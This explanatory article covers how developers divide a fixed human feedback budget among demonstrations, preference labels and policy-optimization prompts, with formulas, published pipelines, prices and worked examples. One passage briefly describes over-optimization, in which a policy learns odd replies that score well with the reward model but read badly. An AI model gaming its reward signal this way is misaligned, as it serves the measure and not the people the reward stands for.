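# Dividing a fixed human feedback budget between demonstrations, preference labels and policy-optimization prompts

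## The stages of alignment training and the human work each needs

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and some capacity to reason, but it only continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Alignment training, also called post-training, turns this model into an assistant that does what people ask, in a manner they approve of.

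Much of that training depends on human work. People write example answers for the model to imitate, judge which of two answers is better, and supply prompts (questions or instructions) on which the model practises. A developer with a fixed amount of money or expert time has to decide how to divide it among these three, and nobody has a general rule. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) called the best division between example answers and the later kinds of feedback "an open question", and Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) still call it an open problem in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*.

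The standard pipeline has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimization. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, and the general account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same three. A single prompt is enough to show how they work: *A customer's parcel is a week late. Write her a reply of exactly two sentences.*

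### A person writes an answer

An annotator reads the prompt and writes: "I am sorry that your parcel is late. It left our depot this morning and should reach you on Thursday." Prompt and answer together make a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Engineers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions; here the action is an answer. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the annotator's answer and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

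$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all demonstrations. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token, so lowering the loss means making the annotator's tokens likelier, each in its place. The prompt need not contribute anything. Meta's developers, in *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of openly released chat models, set the loss to zero on prompt tokens and trained on the answers alone.

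At this stage, people have to write complete, good answers, and often the prompts as well. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. For the first InstructGPT models, these contractors also had to write the prompts, because customers seldom sent instruction-like requests to the plain GPT-3 model.

### A person compares two answers

After SFT, the model can draft passable replies. Suppose it produces two for the parcel prompt. Reply A contains an apology and a delivery day, while reply B reads "Your parcel is late. Please be patient." An annotator picks A. This choice is a preference label, and it requires no writing from the annotator.

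To learn from such choices, developers need a statistical model of how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two scores. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

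Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If reply A has a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted share of judgements favouring A is 73%. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so preference labels can determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, not how good an answer is in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately, by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

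Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to supply them. It is usually a copy of a language model whose final layer, the part that predicts the next token, gives way to one that puts out a single number. With parameters $\phi$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

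The loss is small when the reward model already gives the annotator's choice the higher score, and large when it gives that choice the lower score. With the scores above, the label "A is better" gives a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and eventually reversed their order.

Preference labeling requires people to read and judge answers, and the number of comparisons each task yields depends on its format. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine answers to one prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs, though pairs from the same ranking give the model much of the same information. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale. The developers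 used this rating to set a margin in the loss, so a "significantly better" answer had to score further above the rejected one.

These judgements are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can handle some noise because it predicts probabilities, but its basic form assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

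### The policy practises on new prompts

The reward model can now stand in for the annotator on prompts that no one has answered or judged. Take a fresh one: *A customer wants her money back because the concert has moved to another date. Reply in exactly two sentences.* The policy samples a reply, called a rollout, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become likelier. This is policy optimization. Its usual objective is

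$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The rest is a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

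The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers. Without it, the policy tends to produce strange replies that score well but read badly, a failure called over-optimization. Meta used the penalty for this reason and to keep training stable, setting $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Both Meta and OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

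When a reward model does the scoring, policy optimization needs only prompts from people. Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts for this stage as "without any human labels", and they took all of them from customers' requests. The reward model itself still depends on human comparisons, which become outdated as the policy improves and its answers look less and less like the ones annotators judged. Developers therefore often repeat the process with new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats the whole procedure as ongoing for this reason.

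### Direct preference optimization: two stages in one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference labels directly. The trick is algebraic, and Liu and colleagues set out the steps. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

That is, start from the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiply it up or down according to the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

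$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can carry out. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Put what remains into the reward-model loss and the result is a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

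For the parcel prompt, training widens the gap in probability between the apologetic reply and the curt one, with each measured relative to its probability under the reference policy. People provide the same preference labels as before, but the budget no longer needs to cover policy-optimization prompts because the policy generates no rollouts during training. However, the policy learns only from the answers in the dataset, and Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be better where labels are scarce or the model of preferences is wrong.

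### Automatic checks and GRPO

A few lines of code can check part of what the parcel prompt asks for without a judge, by counting the sentences in the response and returning 1 for exactly two and 0 otherwise. Code can also check responses to mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, and most recent pipelines rely on such checks.

The method that developers commonly pair with them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts, each rollout $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how far that rollout did better or worse than its siblings:

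$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

It then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced it. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes any further gain in the objective once an answer's probability has moved by more than a small fraction $\epsilon$.

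Suppose the policy writes four replies to the concert customer and only one has exactly two sentences. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.75 for the good reply and −0.25 for each of the others, before division by the standard deviation. If all four replies pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal in that round. A prompt's value therefore depends on the policy being trained, which makes a set of prompts harder to value than a set of demonstrations.

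Checks still require some human work because each needs a standard to check against, which may be an answer key, a set of tests, a function for each constraint, or a rubric (a written scoring guide that a person or another model applies). Most answer keys are short. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of an open training recipe, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked responses to 83.5% of their reasoning prompts against reference answers with a median length of five tokens. Writing a rubric for an open-ended request takes more thought than writing a short answer.

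An automatic check also misses any quality it doesn't measure. For example, the sentence counter gives a rude two-sentence reply full marks. Chang and colleagues end their pipeline with a round of GRPO against a reward model that scores such qualities. This round also shows that GRPO doesn't need automatic checks, since it works with any source of scores.

### What published pipelines bought

InstructGPT is the earliest pipeline here with a count for each of the three kinds of data. It used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 for policy optimization. Each ranked prompt yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 ranked prompts correspond to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Treating 13 to 33 as the ratio of demonstrations to preference labels therefore mixes units.

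Llama 2 put much more of its annotation effort into comparisons. Its developers first set aside millions of third-party demonstrations in favour of a smaller number from their own vendors, which improved results, and stopped after collecting 27,540. By then they had compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and found the samples often just as good. They therefore moved annotation effort to comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091, about 51 for every demonstration. This reasoning is sensible, since paying annotators to write more answers helps little if the model already writes as well as they do. Still, 180 examples is a small sample for such a large decision, and the judgement concerned one model on the kinds of prompts Meta cared about in 2023.

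Both cases predate the open recipes of the last year or so, in which other models do most of the writing and judging. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its SFT answers come from stronger models and contain long chains of reasoning that few people would write out. For its 200,000 preference pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote each chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote each rejected one. Neither people nor models judged the pairs, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. For policy optimization, code checks mathematics, programs and explicit constraints, and a model judges general chat. This stage still uses some human work, such as 7,129 prompts from a set of college-level questions whose answers subject experts wrote for examinations.

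Rufus-Air goes further and uses no new human annotation. Its SFT data come from 17 public datasets, and the rewards for its final stage come from a public reward model. Chang and colleagues took the prompts for that stage from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference labels, but did not use the labels in training.

| Pipeline | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Policy-optimization prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
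| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | about 13,000 prompts, answers by contractors | about 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers ranked on each | about 31,000, no labels |
| *Olmo 3*, Think 7B | 2,268,468, answers by other models | 200,000 pairs, no judge | 104,869, with keys, tests, constraint functions or a model as judge |
| Rufus-Air (Chang and colleagues) | 9,014,929, as released in public datasets | none collected | about 186,000 with checks or a model as judge, 75,815 scored by a public reward model |

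Even the order of the stages varies. The Olmo developers run DPO before reinforcement learning with checks. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a fully open Swiss model family, describes running DPO after it.

The dataset sizes in such a table are not a recommended split, because they reflect what each team bought given the prices it faced and the data it already had. OpenAI, for example, could use its customers' prompts. Model-generated answers are cheap enough to collect by the million, so the size of a generated dataset is a poor guide to how many human answers to buy. A large dataset may also be larger than it needed to be. In the Rufus-Air run, scores on held-out tests flattened before the model had finished its first pass through the nine million demonstrations, which hints that fewer might have been enough, at least for the five benchmarks that Chang and colleagues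 tracked.

The Olmo developers tested what happens when a stage is missing. On a subset of their benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both, each figure from a single evaluation run. Each later stage raised the average, and using both raised it most. This comparison doesn't establish how large each dataset should have been. The developers tuned the number of DPO pairs after finding that preference training goes better when it stops early, but not under a shared budget in which each extra pair meant one fewer demonstration.

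## Pricing the labels and stating the budget problem

Developers rarely publish what they pay for human feedback, so most public prices come from researchers who divided a small project's bill by the number of items it produced. These prices show clearly that people cost far more than models and that experts cost far more than crowd workers. They are much weaker evidence on whether a demonstration costs more than a preference label, which is the comparison anyone splitting a budget needs most.

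### Crowd and model prices

*Balancing the Budget*, by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, puts a human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00 and a human preference label at $0.67. The researchers also used GPT-4o to produce both kinds of data for grade-school mathematics, paying $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label at February 2025 prices. Both GPT-4o prices come from the same project, so they can be compared, and their ratio is about 2:1. The human prices come from different sources. Lee and colleagues paid $0.67 per label through Google Cloud's annotation service for work published in 2024, while the demonstration price comes from a 2021 article by Kiela and colleagues on Dynabench, a platform for building language benchmarks. Taken literally, the human prices make a demonstration 0.75 to 1.5 times as expensive as a preference label. The paper summarizes the ratio as 2:1 to 1:1,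 which makes demonstrations relatively more expensive than those prices imply.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated a higher price for preference labels, $1.30 to $1.55 each. They divided the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset, at least $60,000, by the dataset's 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The bill covers only annotators' pay, so the estimate is closer to a floor than an average. Their model-generated labels cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. Nearly all of this paid for judging, because the judge model voted 32 times on every pair. For helpfulness, a single vote would have cost about $0.0003.

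Nathan Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a rougher range for 2026. A human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. Simpler human judgements still cost very little. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, a quarter of which was the platform's fee. At £9 an hour, the rest paid for about 19 seconds of work per comment.

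| Item | From people | From a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label on a short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Preference label | $0.67 | $0.0011 | *Balancing the Budget* |
| Preference label | $1.30 to $1.55 | $0.0102 to $0.0194 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Preference label | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Demonstration | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.0023 | *Balancing the Budget* |

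Human labels cost roughly a hundred times as much as model-made ones, which raises the question of why anyone buys them. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or model-made preference data at matched cost. At every budget up to $1,000, the model-made data did at least as well as any human source. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and then only on helpfulness and for two of the three models.

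This result may overstate the quality of the model-made labels, because another language model judged the answers and could favor the same kinds of answers as the model that made the labels. On a sample of 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, which offers limited reassurance. Human sources also varied a great deal. Training on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models worse than no training. A buyer therefore learns little from the price per label without knowing how people made the labels.

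### Where crowd prices stop applying

Crowd prices apply only when an ordinary reader can write or judge an answer in a minute or two. Much of the current demand is for work that doesn't meet this condition, such as legal memos and financial analyses. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), Mercor, a company that sells training data, had several hundred people on one project writing prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. One writer found Mercor through a copywriting advertisement offering $45 an hour and up. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 in pay alone, more than a hundred times the crowd price of a demonstration.

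Specialists cost more. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found platforms offering $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compiles public job boards, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance, median rates on individual platforms ranged from $24 to $300. These are advertised wages, and laboratories also pay the platform's margin.

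A buyer can turn an hourly wage into a price per usable item with

$$c = \frac{w\,t\,(1+m)}{q},$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $t$ the hours per item, $m$ the extra share for fees and review, and $q$ the fraction of items good enough to keep. The last term matters because, as Lambert notes, teams should expect to throw away more of the early batches.

As an invented example, suppose a mathematician paid $90 an hour takes ten minutes to compare two proofs, fees and review add 30%, and the buyer keeps 80% of the labels. Each usable label then costs about $24. If the same person takes two hours to write a proof, a usable demonstration costs about $293 under the same assumptions, a ratio of 12:1. Crowdworker ratios near 1:1 don't apply to that case, and none of these price lists gives how long experts take to do both jobs for the same prompts.

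The Mercor task produced a demonstration, a policy-optimization prompt and a scoring guide together, so there is no separate price for each. Preference data can also supply demonstrations, since Banerjee and colleagues reused the preferred answer in every pair as one.

### What laboratories spend

Lambert considers a preference-data contract of about $500,000 to be a smaller one, with the data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. That amount would buy about 385,000 labels at $1.30 each, or 50,000 at $10 each.

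Totals for the industry are much less reliable. *Feeding the machine*, an article from late 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion that year, mostly from about five companies, but warns that no good statistics exist. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruiter's guide, says each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. It credits that figure to *TIME*, by way of the data vendor micro1. At that rate, five laboratories would spend about $5 billion, only half of the first estimate. The two estimates may cover different things, and vendors benefit from high estimates.

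Some of the money now goes to reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs with tasks for the policy to practise on and checks to score it. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. At a 2026 machine-learning conference, the investor Brian Zhan said that frontier laboratories were budgeting billions (Zhan, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*). Environments belong with policy-optimization prompts in a budget, so the prompts are not always the cheap item they were for InstructGPT.

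### When compute belongs in the budget

Wang and colleagues left the cost of computing out of their budget because it was so small. Training cost them between $0.00002 per example, for SFT on a model of one billion parameters, and $0.0003, for DPO on one of eight billion. Human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00, which is three to five orders of magnitude more. *Balancing the Budget* gives a similar estimate of one hour for 10,000 examples on a processor that costs $1.75 an hour. That works out to $0.000175 per example, though the paper prints it as $0.00001. At $0.0003 per example, a hundred trial runs on 10,000 examples each would cost about $300.

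Both teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and their models in these cost estimates had at most eight billion parameters. The margin shrinks to between 3 and 50 times when the labels come from a model and cost a tenth of a cent each.

By contrast, computing is a major expense for long agent tasks, because the policy has to attempt each one many times. In a 2025 discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one estimate put the computing for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, and a reply called that too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* projected that computing would reach a few thousand dollars per task within a year. Mechanize sells such tasks and benefits if their price looks small next to the cost of computing, but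 the arithmetic is plausible, since a rollout of 100,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $1.50. For this kind of training, the price of a prompt should include the computing it uses.

### The problem and the rule

Let $n_D$, $n_L$ and $n_P$ be the numbers of demonstrations, preference labels and policy-optimization prompts, and $c_D$, $c_L$ and $c_P$ their unit prices. Let $B$ be the budget and $V$ the quality of the finished model on whatever measure the developer cares about, such as win rate. The problem is

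$$\max_{n_D,\,n_L,\,n_P \ge 0} V(n_D, n_L, n_P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_D n_D + c_L n_L + c_P n_P \le B.$$

Consider moving one dollar from demonstrations to preference labels. The developer gives up $1/c_D$ of a demonstration and gains $1/c_L$ of a label. Quality therefore falls by $(\partial V/\partial n_D)/c_D$ and rises by $(\partial V/\partial n_L)/c_L$, where each derivative is the gain from one more item with everything else fixed. If the rise exceeds the fall, the move is worth making, and if it is smaller, the opposite move is. At the best split neither move helps, so

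$$\frac{1}{c_D}\frac{\partial V}{\partial n_D} = \frac{1}{c_L}\frac{\partial V}{\partial n_L} = \frac{1}{c_P}\frac{\partial V}{\partial n_P} = \lambda.$$

At the optimum, the last dollar spent in each stage buys the same gain, $\lambda$. If the developer buys none of some item, the first dollar spent on it would buy a gain of at most $\lambda$. An item that costs nothing is worth adding until it stops helping, and customers' prompts cost OpenAI almost nothing.

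The rule finds the best split only if each purchase has diminishing returns and spreading the money does no harm. Otherwise, the best plan may be to spend everything on one item. Banerjee and colleagues found something like this when they divided $13,000 between human and model-made preference data. For one model on summarization, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and the best run on model-made data alone won 72%.

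### An example with invented numbers

Suppose demonstrations cost $2, preference labels cost $1, prompts are free, and the model's error follows

$$E = \frac{10}{\sqrt{n_D}} + \frac{20}{\sqrt{n_L}}.$$

Nobody measured this formula. It simply gives each purchase diminishing returns. One more demonstration lowers the error by $5\,n_D^{-3/2}$ and one more label by $10\,n_L^{-3/2}$. Dividing by the prices and setting the results equal gives

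$$\frac{5\,n_D^{-3/2}}{2} = \frac{10\,n_L^{-3/2}}{1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \left(\frac{n_L}{n_D}\right)^{3/2} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n_L}{n_D} = 4^{2/3} \approx 2.52.$$

Each demonstration thus comes with about 2.52 labels, for a combined cost of $4.52. A budget of $9,040 buys 2,000 demonstrations and about 5,040 labels. At that point, spending another $100 on either demonstrations or labels lowers the error by about 0.0028.

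| Share of money on demonstrations | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 452 | 8,136 | 0.692 |
| 25% | 1,130 | 6,780 | 0.540 |
| 44% (best) | 2,000 | 5,040 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 2,260 | 4,520 | 0.508 |
| 75% | 3,390 | 2,260 | 0.592 |
| 90% | 4,068 | 904 | 0.822 |

The error hardly changes near the best split but rises steeply at the extremes. Compared with the best split, dividing the money evenly raises the error by half a percent, while putting 90% into demonstrations raises it by 63%. Demonstrations take 44% of the money but make up only 28% of the items, so an SFT share counted in examples can't be used as a share of dollars unless the prices are equal.

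### The stages change each other's value

The invented formula adds two separate terms, so a preference label is worth the same however many demonstrations came before it. In real training, a label's value depends on those demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, preference training on small models without any demonstrations brought little or no improvement on any task. On mathematics, spending up to a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first raised results by 15 to 20%. A weak result without demonstrations could just mean that demonstrations teach more, but the paper's explanation points to an interaction. The untrained model often answered a problem with a bare number, so labels comparing worked solutions concerned answers it seldom gave. After a few demonstrations, the model normally wrote worked solutions, so the labels applied to the kind of answer it was giving.

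Economists call goods like these complements: more of one raises the value of the other. A simple formula with this property is $V = n_D^{\alpha}\, n_L^{\beta}$, where quality is zero if either number is zero. The equal-gain rule then gives

$$\frac{c_D n_D}{c_L n_L} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

so the money divides in the same proportion whatever the prices, whereas under the additive formula the proportion moves with them. A developer who picks the wrong formula can therefore follow the rule exactly and still get the wrong split.

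The value of policy-optimization prompts depends even more directly on the earlier stages. With GRPO and a pass-or-fail check, a prompt provides no learning signal when all $G$ rollouts get the same reward. If the policy passes each independent attempt with probability $p$, the chance that the rewards differ is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that chance is 8% when $p$ is 0.01 and 99% when $p$ is 0.5, so demonstrations that raise the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 make the same prompts about thirteen times as likely to be useful. If the pass rate rises to 0.99, the chance falls back to 8%, so earlier training can also reduce a prompt's value.

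The gains from the later stages may also overlap. In the *Olmo 3* test, DPO and reinforcement learning together raised the average by 4.0 points, while their separate gains add up to 4.4. Each figure comes from one evaluation run, so the difference could be noise.

### Nobody sees the curve before paying for it

Applying the rule requires knowing the gain from the next dollar, which a developer can learn only by buying labels and training on them. A small purchase can be badly misleading. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on human preferences between summaries. Before this training, the model won 41% of comparisons. After $300 of labels it won 20%, and it rose above 41% only at about $7,800. At $13,000 it won 52%. A buyer who stopped to check after $300 would have concluded that the labels did harm and moved the money elsewhere. The researchers suspect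 that a little training data damaged a skill the model already had, and that improving the skill took more data.

Early gains can mislead in the other direction. With model-generated data, Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness reached 88% on a budget of a few hundred dollars but dropped to 79% at $1,000. Wang and colleagues left the range below 5,000 examples out of their analysis of scale because the curves there were so noisy and sometimes fell as data increased. Many small teams have budgets in that range.

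### Changing an early stage means redoing the later ones

A developer who finds demonstrations underfunded can't just add more at the end because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a new split usually means training again from scratch or rerunning every later stage. Testing splits at 25% intervals takes five full runs for two-way splits and 15 for three-way splits, which is one reason to run these tests on a small model.

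Preference labels can also lose value. Lambert advises collecting preferences on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so another round of SFT can leave existing labels out of date. Buying more is slow because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, and a delay on the buyer's side may not move the delivery date. Demonstrations don't go out of date this way because people write them without reference to the current policy's answers. It is therefore safer to settle the demonstrations first and commit to a large preference contract only once the SFT model is unlikely to change.

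## What a demonstration teaches and what a comparison teaches

Demonstrations and preference labels cost about the same when crowd workers provide them, but an expert demonstration may cost ten times as much as an expert preference label. These ratios are useful only if the buyer also knows how much a model learns from each type of feedback, which depends heavily on the model and on the person giving the feedback.

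### How much one comparison can carry

In information theory, a bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. A question with eight equally likely answers takes three bits. A preference label has only two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit, regardless of how long the two responses are. It carries a full bit only if both values seemed equally likely beforehand and the annotator never errs.

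Real labels carry much less information than that. If every pair was equally hard and the InstructGPT contractors erred independently, their 72.6% agreement rate implies that each picked the better answer about 84% of the time, and a label carried at most 0.36 bits. The average would be somewhat higher if some pairs were easy and others nearly tied. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the yield of comparisons at "a few hundred bits per hour" for each person.

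*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who ration their attention. When an annotator's choice on a pair doesn't depend on the real difference in quality, the labels contain no information about which answer is better or by how much, even though they may look like ordinary noisy judgements.

### A demonstration as a choice among all answers

To put demonstrations on the same scale, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of label as choices from a set of options $C$. The chance that a person chooses option $c$ is

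$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\kappa r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\kappa r(c')}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. At $\kappa = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\kappa$ grows the person almost always picks the best. For a comparison, $C$ holds two answers and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, $C$ holds everything the person could have written.

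A demonstration is informative because the person picks it from a larger set of options than a comparison offers. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path across it, the robot learns to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out all the paths that never reach the goal.

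A small invented case shows the size of the advantage. Suppose replies to the late-parcel customer come in eight tones, numbered from 1 (curt) to 8 (effusive). The company wants one of these tones and the developer has no idea which, so the developer is missing three bits of information. A perfect demonstrator supplies all three by writing one reply in the right tone. Perfect comparisons take three rounds. Comparing reply 1 with reply 8 shows which half of the scale contains the right tone, and two more comparisons each halve what remains. A badly chosen first comparison, such as reply 1 against reply 2, would yield only 0.54 bits on average.

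Now we assume that both people can make mistakes. Each step away from the right tone lowers a reply's score by one point, which multiplies the chance of choosing that reply by a fixed factor, $e^{-\kappa}$. The table gives the average information from one demonstration and from one comparison of replies 1 and 8.

| Factor per step | Demonstrator writes the right tone | Bits per demonstration | Annotator picks the nearer tone | Bits per comparison |
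|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 100% | 3.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 2.17 | 98% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.68 | 88% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0.10 | 70% | 0.15 |

A careful demonstrator supplies more than twice as much information as a careful judge, but this advantage shrinks and then reverses as both become less reliable. The demonstrator can choose any of seven wrong tones, several of them close to the right one, while the judge compares two replies so different that even a careless reader usually notices which is closer to the right tone. At the 12:1 price ratio in the mathematician example, even a perfect demonstrator would supply less information per dollar than the judge.

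*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same reversal in simulations of a learner that chooses which kind of feedback to request. Comparisons taught more when the simulated person was very unreliable, and demonstrations taught more when the person was reliable, even though both kinds of feedback had the same $\kappa$. In practice, judging is often easier than demonstrating, which would favour comparisons further. The paper concludes that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons isn't always right, and recommends first measuring people's reliability by asking for feedback on tasks with known answers. It also found that overestimating a person's reliability is much more harmful than underestimating it. SFT has no setting for reliability and makes every demonstrated answer more likely, mistakes included,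 so a buyer with weak demonstrators has to filter the demonstrations before training.

A real prompt has far more than eight possible answers, so a real demonstration could carry far more than three bits. But much of that information is useless. A company that wants an apology and a delivery date learns nothing useful from the writer's choice of "parcel" over "package". The learner also has to guess, in part, which answers the writer was choosing from. An annotator with five minutes chooses among answers that can be written in five minutes, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner who assumes the wrong set of options may draw the wrong conclusions about what the person values.

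### Judging is often easier than writing

SFT does little to make a model better than its demonstrators. Comparisons can improve it beyond that level because people can often recognize an answer better than any they could write. Meta moved its annotators to comparisons for this reason once Llama 2's samples rivalled the answers the annotators wrote.

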